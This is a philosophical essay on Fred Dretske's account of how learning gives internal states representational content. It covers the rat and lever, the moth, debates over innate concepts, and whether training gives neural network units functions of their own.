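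Dretske's 1988 solution begins by identifying behaviour with a process in which an internal state C causes a movement M. If a scientist pushes a rat's paw down on a lever, the paw moves but the rat has not done anything. The rat presses the lever only when something inside it causes the movement. If behaviour is this process, we can ask why C causes M rather than some other movement, or nothing at all.

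Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, retell his main example, which goes like this:

1. A light in a rat's cage sometimes comes on. Call this condition F. The rat can see, so it has some internal state C that occurs when the light is on. C indicates F.
2. At the start, C has no influence on whether the rat presses the lever, which is the movement M.
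3. Sooner or later the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and gets food. Pressing it in the dark brings nothing.
4. As this happens again and again, the food strengthens the link between C and M, until C causes the rat to press the lever.
5. The rat has many internal states, and C gained control of the lever because it was the one that occurred when pressing paid. It occurred then because it indicates that the light is on.
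6. C thereby acquires the function of indicating that the light is on. From then on it represents the light as being on, whether or not the light really is.

Dretske calls the change in steps 4 and 5 recruitment. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, summarizes the resulting theory as the claim that C represents that s is F if and only if C was recruited to cause some bodily movement because it indicated that s is F. For Dretske, the rat's desire for food is its tendency to form such links between internal states and movements when a movement brings food. Dretske counts C as a simple belief because it now both represents the world and guides the rat's movements. He borrowed the idea that beliefs are maps by which we steer from Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong.

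Dretske's account depends heavily on the notion of function. Stich (1990) points out in *Building Belief* that Dretske never analysed this notion and relied on readers' intuitive grasp of it.

### Two kinds of cause

Dretske explains the role of meaning by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. Lockery and Stich illustrate the distinction with a visit to a friend's house on a day that is getting warmer, when the garage door suddenly opens. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the door's motor. The rise in temperature was the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever led the friend to connect the thermostat to the door. Perhaps he wanted to cool the house, let the dog out in hot weather, or play a joke. His reason explains why heat opens the door instead of, for example, ringing the doorbell.

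In a later article, *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), Dretske uses a computer as an example. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

When the trained rat presses the lever, the light is the triggering cause, and a neuroscientist could in principle trace every step from the eye to the paw without mentioning meaning. The structuring cause is that, during training, C indicated the light and pressing the lever in the light brought food. Both explanations can be true because they answer different questions. A person's beliefs and wishes explained the garage door's wiring, so that example could not show where meaning originally comes from. The rat's case is better in this respect because, although an experimenter set up the light and the food, nobody chose which of the rat's internal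 states to connect to its paw.

The theory also has to allow for mistakes, because a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, describes a cat that runs to its dish when it hears food pouring in. If the sound of marbles triggers the same internal state, the state has failed to perform its function, and the cat has in effect made a false judgement.

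Rupert gives a harder example, in which a person has an internal state that responds to cows and sometimes to horses. By the strict definition, the state carries only the information that there is a cow or a horse, because that is all it makes certain. But suppose it comes to make the person fetch a milking stool, and this has worked only when the animal was a cow. On Rupert's reading of Dretske, the state then acquires the function of indicating cows, and a horse that sets it off causes an error. This is the right result, but it fits the theory poorly, because if the state never strictly indicated cows, it can't have been recruited for doing so. More accurately, it was recruited because cows were present when fetching the stool worked. Lockery and Stich describe indication more loosely, as a strong correlation, which avoids the problem.

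Ludwig has two deeper objections. The first is that C has no indicator function until it already causes M, so its function cannot explain why it came to cause M. C came to cause M because it used to indicate F, and a thing can indicate without representing anything, as tree rings do. One could reply that mentioning C's content is a way of pointing to that history, but Ludwig answers that it is then mysterious why we don't simply mention the history. The objection counts against Dretske's claim that content explains behaviour, but not against his claim that learning gives states content, which is the part that matters for concepts.

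The second objection, which bears directly on concepts, is that the rat's state causes one kind of movement, whereas a belief can lead to almost anything. If a man believes that someone has insulted him, he may return the insult, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. Saying that the state was recruited for one of these effects would not explain the others. Dretske might say that learning recruits a state to work with other states rather than to produce a particular movement. Ludwig replies that simple reinforcement is then no longer a model of how recruitment happens, and he doubts that anything coherent could replace it. A concept is supposed to recur in many thoughts, so explaining how a state acquires a single use is at best the beginning of an account of concepts.

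### Recruitment in a sea slug

Dretske's story about the rat is a sketch, and the brain might not work that way. Lockery and Stich compared it with the neuroscience of 1989. Neuroscientists had already firmly established that some states of the nervous system vary with particular stimuli, as Dretske's C does, and that stimulating the right places in the brain or spinal cord can produce twitches, blinks and other simple movements. They did not yet know how learning connects those states to the movements.

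Scientists then knew little about how this happens in operant conditioning, the rat's kind of learning, in which the reward depends on what the animal does. They knew more about classical conditioning, in which an event follows a stimulus whatever the animal does, as when Pavlov's dogs heard a bell and then got meat powder. Lockery and Stich argue that the two are alike in the respect that matters, because both strengthen one of many possible connections, the one that starts from an indicator of the relevant stimulus.

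Their main evidence comes from *Aplysia*, a sea slug. When something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout, the animal pulls in its gill. Sensory neurons respond to touch on particular parts of the siphon and connect directly to the motor neurons that move the gill. A shock to the tail makes the gill withdraw much more strongly. In experiments published in 1983, two teams repeatedly paired activity in one sensory neuron with a shock to the tail. Afterwards the gill responded more strongly to that neuron, but not to another that they had not paired with the shock. Later work traced the change to the junction between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron.

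This fits Dretske's sketch well. The sensory neuron corresponds to C, the motor neuron produces M, and the shock strengthens one connection out of many. But the connection exists before the training and only becomes stronger, whereas the friend with the garage door had to run a new wire. Lockery and Stich think this difference doesn't matter, so long as what C indicates helps explain why its connection grew stronger and not another's.

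It is less clear that the experiments show this much. The connection strengthened because the neuron was active at the right time, and touch was relevant only because it normally makes the neuron active. Ludwig raises a similar doubt about reward in general, on the grounds that the process that forms the link is sensitive only to what reaches the animal, not to the more distant facts that the animal's states are supposed to represent. Dretske can reply that outside the laboratory the neuron is active at the right time because something is touching the siphon, so the more distant fact is still part of the explanation.

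### Why a slug's belief might be a poor model of ours

According to Lockery and Stich, Dretske thought that the main difference between such simple beliefs and a person's belief that there is beer in the fridge is that people have far more beliefs, in much richer networks. Lockery and Stich disagree, because human beliefs are very specific. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person for him to marry, but he did not believe that his mother would be, although Jocasta was his mother. People can also believe one thing without believing a logically equivalent one, if they haven't noticed the equivalence. And they have beliefs about things they cannot reliably identify. Fred may believe that the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond without knowing how to tell a diamond from a fake.

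Lockery and Stich doubt that recruitment can produce content this specific, because an indicator always indicates many things. Suppose the rat only sometimes gets food when it presses the lever in the light. If C represents only what led to its recruitment, it represents only the flashes that came with food. That seems wrong, since the rat cannot tell these flashes from the others and keeps pressing when no food comes. If C represents everything that activates it, it can never misrepresent, and the rat has no false beliefs. They conclude that neither reading gives a good model of human belief.

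Dretske's earlier theory answers some of this. Being the queen of Thebes and being Oedipus's mother are different properties, and no law of nature connects them, so a signal can carry the information that a woman has one without carrying the information that she has the other. Logically equivalent beliefs are harder to tell apart, because any signal that makes one certain makes the other certain too, and there is no counterpart to the rust that showed what the child meant by "water". As for the diamond, Dretske said he was describing only elementary concepts, the kind people learn from examples. That is a fair defence, but it means his theory leaves out a large share of adults' concepts, including many that they pick up from what other people say.

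Lockery and Stich still think that Dretske found a kind of explanation that psychology needs, at least for animals. A complete description of a rat's nervous system would explain how the light makes it press the lever, but not why this rat presses the lever when its identical twin does not. Explaining that difference requires knowing what happened to each rat and what its internal states indicated at the time.

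## Why would learned functions yield concepts and inherited ones only experience?

Evolution, like learning, can give an internal state a function. Rats have eyes because eyes helped their ancestors find food and avoid danger, so a state of a rat's visual system can have the function of indicating light before the rat has learned anything. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske used this difference in origin to distinguish experiences from thoughts, which include beliefs and judgements. He held that experiences represent things through systemic functions, which come from evolution, and that thoughts represent things through acquired functions, which come from learning.

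### Calibrating the senses

Skokowski explains the idea with a speedometer whose dial has no markings. The needle's position depends on the car's speed, so it indicates the speed very precisely, but a driver can't do much with it. Adding markings calibrates the instrument, and the needle can then guide the driver. On this view, learning calibrates states that the senses already supply. A tree looks the same to a child after she has learned what trees are, just as the needle moves the same way after the markings are added.

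Dretske, in *Experience as Representation*, defends the separation between experience and concepts with several cases. A person can see a clock hand move without believing that it is moving, or believe that it is moving without seeing it move. An infant who looks at five fingers has a different experience from one who looks at four, although she can't judge that there are five because she can't count. Adults can use their concept FIVE to describe her experience. In an example that Skokowski recounts, someone who can count is briefly shown seven cards and then eight, and he believes both times that there were seven, even though his experiences differed.

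The division also applies to what people know about their own minds. A child can be aware of the colour red without having the concept RED, but she needs the concept to know that something looks red to her, because that knowledge is a thought. Children do not understand that they represent things until they are three or four. Dretske nevertheless thought it obvious that two-year-olds are conscious.

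Not every systemic function produces an experience. In Marr's theory of vision, for example, the visual system registers zero-crossings, but nobody is aware of them. Dretske therefore added the condition, which Skokowski traces to Evans, that a state with a systemic function is an experience only if learning can calibrate it. People can learn to sort things by colour but not by zero-crossings.

Under this condition, an animal that couldn't learn at all would have no experiences, however good its senses were. A newborn that had not yet learned anything could still have them, because its senses would supply states from which it could later learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute about whether a creature with no concepts could represent the world. Peacocke argued in 1992 that it could not, and later changed his mind. Dretske takes a middle position, that such a creature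 could have experiences, but only if it could acquire concepts.

Michael Tye proposed a similar theory in the same year, in which an experience is a state whose content is poised, abstract and nonconceptual. Content is poised if it is available to the system that forms beliefs and desires, a condition that zero-crossings fail. It is abstract if no particular object is part of it, so someone who hallucinates a pink rat can have the same kind of experience as someone who sees one. Dretske agrees about hallucination, and compares it to a radar screen that shows an approaching aircraft when there is none. But none of Tye's three conditions concerns a state's origin. A state reshaped by learning could still be an experience for Tye, whereas Dretske's division appears to rule this out.

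Dretske wrote that the division between systemic and acquired functions expresses the same idea as his earlier contrast between analog and digital coding. But the two distinctions seem different, since the first concerns how a state got its function and the second concerns how the state carries information. Nothing in the definitions prevents evolution from producing a state that discards everything except one feature, or prevents learning from adding detail to an experience. So Dretske needs a reason to think that inherited functions belong to analog states and learned functions to digital ones.

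### Three arguments for requiring learning

His work suggests three such reasons, although he did not set them out as formal arguments. One concerns the explanation of behaviour:

1. A thought is a state whose meaning helps to explain what the individual does.
2. A state's meaning helps to explain this only if the state came to control the individual's behaviour because of what it indicated to that individual.
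3. Recruitment through learning gives states control of behaviour for this reason.
4. Evolution does not, because the individual's genes connect the state to the behaviour, whatever the state goes on to indicate in that individual's life.
5. So only states with learned functions are thoughts.

Since concepts are constituents of thoughts, an individual without learned functions would have no concepts.

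Another argument starts from the richness of experience:

1. An experience carries many pieces of information about a thing at once.
2. To apply a concept to the thing is to be in a state that carries one of these pieces and leaves out the rest.
3. Individuals come to have such states only by learning.
4. So individuals come to have concepts only by learning.

One of Dretske's examples from 1983 casts doubt on the third premise. A computer program that recognises the letter A has to discard information about the letter's size, colour and orientation. But an engineer can write such a program by hand, so a system can pick out one feature without having learned to do so. If engineers can design a state like this, evolution can presumably produce one too.

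The argument also does not make clear whether the rich state has to be an experience. If it does, a neural network with no evolved senses has nothing to extract a concept from. If any rich body of information is enough, the brightness values of a photograph would qualify, and the network's lack of experience would not prevent it from extracting a concept.

A third argument appeals to the fact that people can correct their concepts:

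1. An individual who has a concept can change how she applies it when it leads her into error.
2. Learning can change a learned function during an individual's life, but it cannot change an inherited one.
3. So concepts have learned functions.

Dretske's examples give this argument some support. He described a child's concept of water as becoming more like an adult's over time, and he denied that the device that signals gear changes has a concept because it could not adjust its ranges. However, the second premise is too strong, and the argument shows at most that concepts must be open to learning. Evolution might supply a state that already has a function and that learning can later refine. The state's owner could then correct her use of it even though she had not learned it.

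The case for the tie therefore rests mainly on the argument from the explanation of behaviour.

### A moth and its ancestors

In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske discussed a moth whose ears are sensitive to the high-pitched cries of bats. A loud cry produces an internal state C, which makes the moth dive. Dretske denied that the moth dives because C means "bat", even though C indicates that a bat is near and diving is the right response. The moth didn't learn to dive, because its genes built the connection between C and diving. It would dive at the same sound even if the sound had stopped indicating bats before the moth hatched.

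Ganson, in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, presents the same reasoning with predators and poisonous frogs. Some dart frogs are so poisonous that predators have no chance to learn from their mistakes and have to inherit the tendency to avoid the frogs' bright colours. If the poisonous frogs disappear from an area, leaving only harmless frogs that look like them, the colours no longer indicate poison, but the predators still avoid them. By contrast, a predator that has learned from unpleasant encounters to avoid the colours of wasps will usually stop once the colours no longer predict anything unpleasant.

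Ganson mentions that habits are an exception, because an animal with a habit keeps responding after the rewards or punishments have stopped. This is awkward for anyone who thinks the difference lies in whether the behaviour persists. Dretske can avoid the difficulty by appealing to how the connection arose. The habit began because a state indicated something to that animal, and this remains true after the habit is fixed.

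Ganson's main reply is that even when a response is inherited, information explains whether it succeeds. Suppose 80 of every 100 brightly coloured frogs are poisonous. A predator that avoids them all is right 80 per cent of the time. If harmless frogs multiply until only 20 in 100 are poisonous, the same response is right only 20 per cent of the time, although nothing in the predator's nervous system has changed. Dretske could accept this, because he already holds that inherited states such as experiences represent things, and explaining why a response succeeds does not by itself explain why the animal makes it.

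A more serious objection is that what C indicated in the moth's ancestors does seem to explain why the present moth dives when it is in C. C indicated bats, and the ancestors that dived when in C survived to breed. Whether the objection works depends on a dispute in the philosophy of biology over what natural selection can explain.

Elliott Sober argued in 1984 that selection explains why a trait is common in a population but not why any particular individual has it. *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* (2022), which defends this "negative view", compares selection to a woman's choice of partners. Her preferences may explain why all her partners have had blue eyes rather than brown, but not why Thom, one of them, has blue eyes. Similarly, selection might explain why most moths dive without explaining why a particular moth does.

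Karen Neander replied that selection is cumulative. When it spreads one useful change through a population, later changes become more likely to occur in animals that already have the first. Suppose that a trait requires two mutations, that one animal in a thousand carries the first, and that the second arises once in a million births. The second mutation will then arise in an animal with the first once in a billion births, on average. If selection has spread the first mutation to every animal, this will happen once in a million births. Selection therefore seems to help explain how individuals come to have complex traits. A defender of Sober can answer that selection explains why there are animals with both mutations, but not why any particular animal has them.

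Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, sets out Sober's reasoning in detail. Sober imagines organisms that each have a single parent. One organism with trait G has two offspring, while another with the rival trait B has none. If selection had favoured B instead, the first organism would have had either no offspring or offspring with G. In neither case would the two actual offspring have had B. Sober concludes that selection does not explain why they have G rather than B. Joel Pust noticed that this argument also assumes that an organism could not have had a different parent.

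Birch grants the assumption but rejects the test, on which selection helps to explain why an individual has G rather than B only if the individual would have had B under different selection. Birch imagines a dark moth with dark parents, in a place where pale moths never live long enough to breed. If the parents had carried the gene for pale colouring, the moth would not have existed, so it would not have been pale. By the same kind of test, the parents' genes do not help to explain why their offspring is dark rather than pale, which is absurd.

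Birch suggests that Michael Strevens offers a better test. We construct the most plausible story in which the individual has a different trait, then ask which actual events would have had to be different. Consider an insect that looks like a stick. In the most plausible story in which it looks like a leaf instead, its ancestors passed through many intermediate forms. Under the selection that actually occurred, predators would have eaten those forms, so the story requires different selection. Selection therefore helps explain why the insect looks like a stick.

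*Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* maintains that this criticism looks plausible at first but fails given what such explanations have to achieve. Cheng, in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, thinks the two sides are partly explaining different things. Neander's side wants to explain the whole fact that an organism has a trait, while Sober's wants to explain only why it has this trait rather than another. Cheng still considers the negative view false as a universal claim, because there are exceptions when organisms live in symbiosis, when genes pass between organisms other than by descent, and when selection acts on genes themselves.

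Birch's test can give different answers about why the moth dives, depending on the alternative we consider. If we ask why it dives rather than flying straight on, the most plausible alternative might involve a single mutation that breaks the connection, with selection unchanged. If we ask why it dives rather than making a quite different manoeuvre, selection is more likely to matter. So Dretske's fourth premise may be false for some contrasts and true for others.

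Even where selection matters, the explanation refers to what the ancestors' states indicated, not to what this moth's state indicates now. Dretske can say that this is why the meaning of the moth's own state doesn't help explain its behaviour. But his explanation of the rat's behaviour also refers to earlier states, the ones that occurred when pressing the lever brought food. The only difference is that those states belonged to the same rat.

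According to Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Daniel Dennett asked in 1991 why it should matter whether learning, evolution or a designer connects an internal state to a suitable response. A simple answer is that if learning weren't required, plants and thermostats would act on thoughts. The scarlet gilia, one of Dretske's examples, changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer, so something inside the plant must indicate the season and cause the change. But nobody wants to say that the plant thinks it is summer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying by itself. One might add that an agent needs some independence from the information that went into its original construction, and that a creature gains this independence by learning.

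This is a good reason to deny thoughts to plants, but a weaker reason to require that every concept be learned. A creature might inherit a concept and use it together with what it learns, which would make it very unlike a plant.

### Concepts without learning

Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, reconstructs Fodor's argument for inherited concepts, the best-known one, from a 1981 paper. On the usual view at the time, people learn a concept by forming and testing hypotheses about what it applies to. Someone who already has UNMARRIED and MAN might learn BACHELOR this way. But if a concept is not built from others, the hypothesis has to contain the concept the person is trying to learn, as in "a thing is red if and only if it is red". So nobody can learn concepts of this kind.

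Fodor added that nearly all concepts that correspond to single words are of this kind, because attempts to define them fail. The verb "paint" seems to mean "cover the surface of something with paint", but if a paint factory explodes and covers the bystanders, it has not painted them. Requiring that a person do the covering is not enough, because Michelangelo covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint and was arguably painting a picture on the ceiling rather than painting the ceiling. Adding that covering the surface must be the person's main intention also fails, because when Michelangelo dipped his brush, he meant to cover it with paint, but he did not paint it. Fodor also cited experiments in which people understood words like "bachelor" no more slowly than words like "man", which suggests that they do not work through a definition.

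Dretske can answer that recruitment does not involve testing hypotheses, so the rat did not need to wonder beforehand whether the light mattered. Roskies, who thinks that learning a concept draws on awareness, would say that recruitment alone does not count as concept learning. In 1998 Fodor himself gave up the claim that nearly all these concepts are innate, though he still held that they have no parts. Horsey supports this change with a theory that people develop perceptual detectors for the things they meet. Innate mechanisms guide this development, much as some animals have an instinct to learn particular things, but the concepts themselves are not innate. *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity* goes further and denies that any concepts are innate, arguing that a theory that starts from nonconceptual content does not need them. This removes one reason to believe in innate concepts, but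 whether any exist is partly a question for experiment.

The relevant experiments concern what psychologists call core knowledge, a small set of abilities that infants seem to have very early. In a 1985 study by Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind it. Sometimes the screen stopped when it reached the box, and sometimes it swung the full 180 degrees, as if the box were not there. The infants looked longer at the full swing, although they had already grown used to it. They seemed to expect that the hidden box still existed and would block the screen.

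Spelke concludes from work of this kind that infants' grasp of objects belongs to thought rather than to perception. Susan Carey also holds that infants have innate conceptual representations of objects, because these representations support expectations and guide action in ways that sensory ones do not. If Spelke and Carey are right, nobody has to learn the concept OBJECT, and Dretske's division is wrong.

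Dretske could reply that five months is long enough to learn a good deal about objects, since an infant has watched many things disappear behind others by then. Critics have also suggested that infants look longer at the full swing simply because it contains more movement. Both replies depend on the details of one experiment, and they would be weaker if newborns showed similar expectations. He could instead say that the infant's representation of the box is part of a sophisticated perceptual system, but this is harder to maintain when the box is out of sight, since no information about it is reaching her eyes.

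Dretske also once left room for innate concepts. In 1983, after describing how a child learns to respond to birds, he wrote that nothing of cognitive significance happens until such structures develop, unless we are born with them "preformed". On that view, a structure is a concept because it extracts a piece of information from varied experiences and puts it in a single form. Learning is the normal way to get such a structure but not the only possible one. This view fits core knowledge well but conflicts with his 1995 claim that conceptual states in general have their content through learning. If Dretske keeps the allowance for innate concepts, learning is not necessary for having concepts. If he withdraws it, he has to explain why an inherited structure that has the same function as a learned one is not a concept, and his only explanation is the argument about the moth.

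### Learning without concepts

Learning can also change how things look and sound, which creates the opposite problem. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues (2006) tested infants in the United States and Japan on the English sounds "r" and "l", which Japanese does not distinguish. The infants had learned to turn their heads towards a toy when a repeated sound changed. At 6 to 8 months, both groups responded correctly about 65 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. At 10 to 12 months, the American infants had improved to about 74 per cent and the Japanese infants had fallen to about 60. Evolution cannot explain this difference, because the infants' perception had adjusted to the language they heard around them.

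Through learning, something in the American infants has come to respond more reliably to the difference between "r" and "l". If learned functions were enough for concepts, these infants would have concepts of both sounds. That seems wrong because, as Shea observed of English-speaking adults, hearing the difference does not require a representation of either sound that the hearer could use in deliberate thinking.

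Adults' perception changes too. In an experiment by Takeo Watanabe, José Náñez and Yuka Sasaki (2001), people had to identify letters in the middle of a screen while dots moved in the background. Five per cent of the dots moved in the same direction, too few for people to tell which direction it was. After many sessions, they were better at detecting motion in that direction, but not in others, when 10 per cent of the dots moved together. Their visual systems had become more sensitive, but they had not acquired a concept, since they could already think about all the directions involved.

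Dretske could answer that learning of this kind alters the supply of information without giving any state a new function. Evolution might have given hearing the general job of adapting to the sounds around an infant, so the adjusted states would still have systemic functions. Similarly, a mechanic who oils the unmarked speedometer makes its needle more accurate without adding markings to the dial. This answer also fits Dretske's complaint in 1981 that psychologists confuse sensing with recognition by finding recognition at every stage of perception.

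Kuhl's experiment illustrates the difference Dretske needs. While the infants were hearing speech at home, nothing rewarded them for responding differently to "r" and "l". In the laboratory, a toy rewarded them for turning their heads when the sound changed, so a state that indicated the change gained control of that movement because of what it indicated. On his account, the infants may have acquired a very simple concept of a change in sound during the test, but they had not acquired concepts of "r" and "l" at home.

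The experiment with the dots is harder to deal with. Aaron Seitz and Watanabe (2003) repeated it with four directions of motion, one of which always accompanied the letters that people were looking for. People improved only at detecting that direction. So success in spotting the right letter may act like a reward and determine which sensory states learning strengthens. Dretske could still reply that the motion did not come to control any response during the sessions. His requirement would then be stricter than his definition of an acquired function suggests. The state must come to guide what the individual does because of what it indicates, and a learned change in what it indicates is not enough, even if something like a reward produced that change.

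Training a neural network adjusts the units that respond to edges as well as those that respond to birds, so if being learned were enough to make something a concept, a network that sorts photographs would have a concept for every kind of edge it detects. The stricter requirement, control over what the system does, might exclude the edge detectors, but not automatically. They also affect the network's answer, and training kept their weights because those weights reduced error.

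## Does training give a network's states functions of their own?

Dretske's account of learned functions seems to suit neural networks well, yet in *Machines and the mental* (1985), a lecture to the American Philosophical Association, he argued that machines do not have beliefs. His main example, quoted at length in Beckermann's *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* (1989), is a police dog that has learned to wag its tail when it smells marijuana in travellers' luggage. An officer who sees the tail move comes to believe that there is marijuana in the bag, but Dretske denied that the dog believes this.

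A state of the dog's brain occurs when marijuana is nearby, so in one sense it means that marijuana is nearby. The state also causes the dog to wag its tail, but Dretske held that the state's meaning does not help to explain the wagging. When Dretske smells marijuana and wags his finger, the meaning of his internal state does help to explain what he does. He thought machines were like the dog, because they pick up information and respond to it, but the meaning of their internal signs makes no difference to their behaviour.

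He used a doorbell to show how meaning could affect behavior. The sound means that someone is at the door because the two go together. A person who has often experienced this correlation reacts to the bell differently from someone who has not, so the correlation has changed how her brain processes the sound.

Beckermann objects that a dog could meet this condition. Suppose a dog called Hasso hears a bell whenever there is food in his bowl, and learns to run to the kitchen when it rings. This correlation has changed how his brain processes the sound, so by Dretske's reasoning the meaning of the bell explains why he runs. Beckermann also doubts that the meaning explains anything, even in this case. If Hasso's owner starts ringing the bell only when it is raining, the bell means something new, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen.

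Dretske's 1988 theory can handle the rain case, because it explains Hasso's behaviour by what the bell indicated while he was learning. But it also implies that Hasso has beliefs, since he is in the same position as the rat with the lever, whose internal state Dretske counted as a simple belief. The police dog seems to have beliefs too, because it also learned its response. The division that matters is then between systems whose internal states gained control of behaviour through learning and systems whose states did not, rather than between people and everything else. A machine that learns might belong in the first group, with the rat.

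In *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), Dretske still concluded that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible. According to Butlin, this was because Dretske thought intelligence must be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be one. Butlin finds this surprising, because *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in neural networks. The argument has some force against a program whose author wrote all its rules and decided what each symbol stood for, but less against a trained network. Engineers choose the number of units and how training will adjust the weights, but they do not install a state that responds to birds, so that state is a product of learning even though the network is an artefact.

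A reply in the same journal issue, *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), questions whether it would matter if designers had installed the state. A machine may acquire a new state that represents something, or a state it had from the start may come to represent something later. Designers could therefore build in states that are bound to acquire certain contents once the machine starts dealing with its surroundings. For example, a delivery robot might leave the factory with a state that its camera triggers at kerbs but that comes to represent kerbs only after experience has connected it to the brakes. The units of a network are a little like this, since they exist before training but do not yet have a function.

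### How training recruits a unit

A simple case shows how a unit could get such a job. Suppose that a network sorts photographs into birds and non-birds. Its output unit adds up the signals it receives and turns the sum into a number ŷ between 0 and 1, which is the network's estimate of the probability that the picture shows a bird. The correct answer, y, is 1 for a bird and 0 for anything else. Let h be the activation of one of the units connected to the output unit, and w the weight of that connection. After each picture, the usual training rule changes w by an amount proportional to

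(y − ŷ)h

The part in brackets is the network's error. Multiplying it by h means that the weight changes only if the unit was active.

Suppose also that half the pictures show birds, that h is 1 when the unit fires and 0 when it does not, and that the network starts by answering 0.5 every time. Each bird that makes the unit fire pushes the weight up by 0.5, and each non-bird that makes it fire pushes the weight down by 0.5. If the unit fires on 90 per cent of birds and 10 per cent of non-birds, the average push per picture is

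(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5) − (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.225 − 0.025 = 0.20

so the weight grows. A unit that fires on half of the birds and half of the non-birds gets an average push of 0.125 − 0.125 = 0. If a unit fires on 10 per cent of birds and 90 per cent of non-birds, the average push is −0.20, and its activity comes to count against the answer "bird".

All three units fire on exactly half of the pictures. They differ only in what their firing indicates, so that must be why one gains influence over the answer "bird" and another does not. This is recruitment as Dretske described it, with the unit's firing in place of the rat's internal state and the answer "bird" in place of pressing the lever.

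The unit's final influence also depends on how well it indicates birds. Nine times as many birds as non-birds set it off, so if the network had no other useful unit, the weight would stop growing once the network gave an output of 0.9 whenever this unit fired. Each bird that set it off would then push the weight up by 0.1 and each non-bird would push it down by 0.9, and these pushes would cancel out.

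Butlin argues that the same thing happens in real networks. His example is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that assigns photographs to 1,000 categories. During training, some pattern of activation comes to correlate with pictures of pandas. Training tends to keep combinations of weights that make this pattern lead to the answer "panda", because they reduce error. So the pattern comes to influence the answer because it indicates pandas, as Dretske's account requires.

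### Differences from the rat

The rat could see, so its internal state indicated the light before any learning. Learning changed only what that state caused. Training a network changes what a unit causes, but it also adjusts the weights leading into the unit, and so changes what the unit indicates. A unit may therefore come to indicate birds because it already influenced the answer, whereas Dretske's account requires it to have gained that influence because it indicated birds.

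In the example, while the unit is active, the weight on one of its inputs, x, changes in proportion to (y − ŷ)wx. If w is zero, the input weight does not change, so training can reshape a unit only once the unit has some effect on the answer. After that, w and the input weight change together. But at each step w still changes because of what the unit indicates then, which is the kind of explanation Dretske wanted. Reshaping may even fill a gap in his theory, which does not explain how the right state develops in a child's brain, because in a network we can work out how this happens.

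Another difference is that the unit is not fully reliable. When it fires, there is a one in ten chance that the picture does not show a bird, so by Dretske's strict definition it never carries the information that there is a bird. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that some later theories require only that a state make something more probable. Training requires no more than that, since a unit that fires on 55 per cent of birds and 45 per cent of non-birds still gets a push of 0.025. However, it seems wrong to say that a unit only slightly better than chance represents birds. A pattern of activity across many units can indicate birds far more reliably than any single unit, which makes it a better candidate for a concept.

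The rat also had to find the correct movement for itself, whereas a classifier receives the correct answer after every picture. Programs that learn from reward are closer to the rat. Butlin discusses one that learned to play Atari games from the score alone. It estimates how many points will eventually follow from each move, and corrects the estimate after making the move. Suppose a move earns nothing but leads to a position from which the program estimates that 10 more points will follow. If it multiplies future points by 0.9 and had estimated the move's value at 2, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, so it raises its estimate. In this way it can learn to make moves for the sake of what they make possible later.

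Butlin concludes that the game-playing program has goals and AlexNet does not, because AlexNet's answers have no effect on which picture comes next. He still thinks AlexNet's states have functions. A heart also has a function, although it doesn't pursue anything. This result would be uncomfortable for Dretske, who thought of beliefs as states that guide what an agent does. Either AlexNet has very simple beliefs without being an agent, or a learned indicator function is not enough for a belief.

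### Are the functions really the designers'?

People chose AlexNet's categories and labelled its pictures. If they had sorted the same photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes, training would have strengthened different connections. One might conclude that the functions of its states come from the people who built it, just as a fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much petrol is left only because people use it for that.

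Dretske would have taken this question seriously. *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of lecture notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, quotes an essay in which he compares explaining thought to writing a recipe. A recipe for candy that lists candy as an ingredient does not explain what candy is. Similarly, an account of how a system comes to have thoughts cannot include anyone's interpretation of the system, because interpretations are themselves thoughts. If a network's states mean something only because people take them to, their meaning comes from those people and not from the network.

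Dennett rejects the contrast between borrowed and original meaning. He has never believed that people's thoughts have a meaning that derives from nothing else, a doctrine that he jokes makes us "Unmeant Meaners". If he is right, our meanings come from elsewhere too, so it is no objection that a network's do. But someone who accepts the contrast, as Dretske did, needs a different reply.

*Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (Hurshman, 2024) replies that the parts of opaque neural networks have no functions that derive from anyone's intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) answers with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but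 they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, and the minerals help it last by forming the plates. Forming the plates is therefore arguably the minerals' function. In the same way, if a company uses a chatbot to answer factual questions, any state that helps the chatbot answer them by carrying certain information has the function of carrying that information. The paper calls these "deployment functions".

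Deployment functions allow for mistakes, since a state malfunctions when it fails to carry the information it should. The paper argues that they also fit the work of researchers who study the insides of networks, because these researchers usually want to know why a system succeeds or fails at its present task, whatever task it was trained on.

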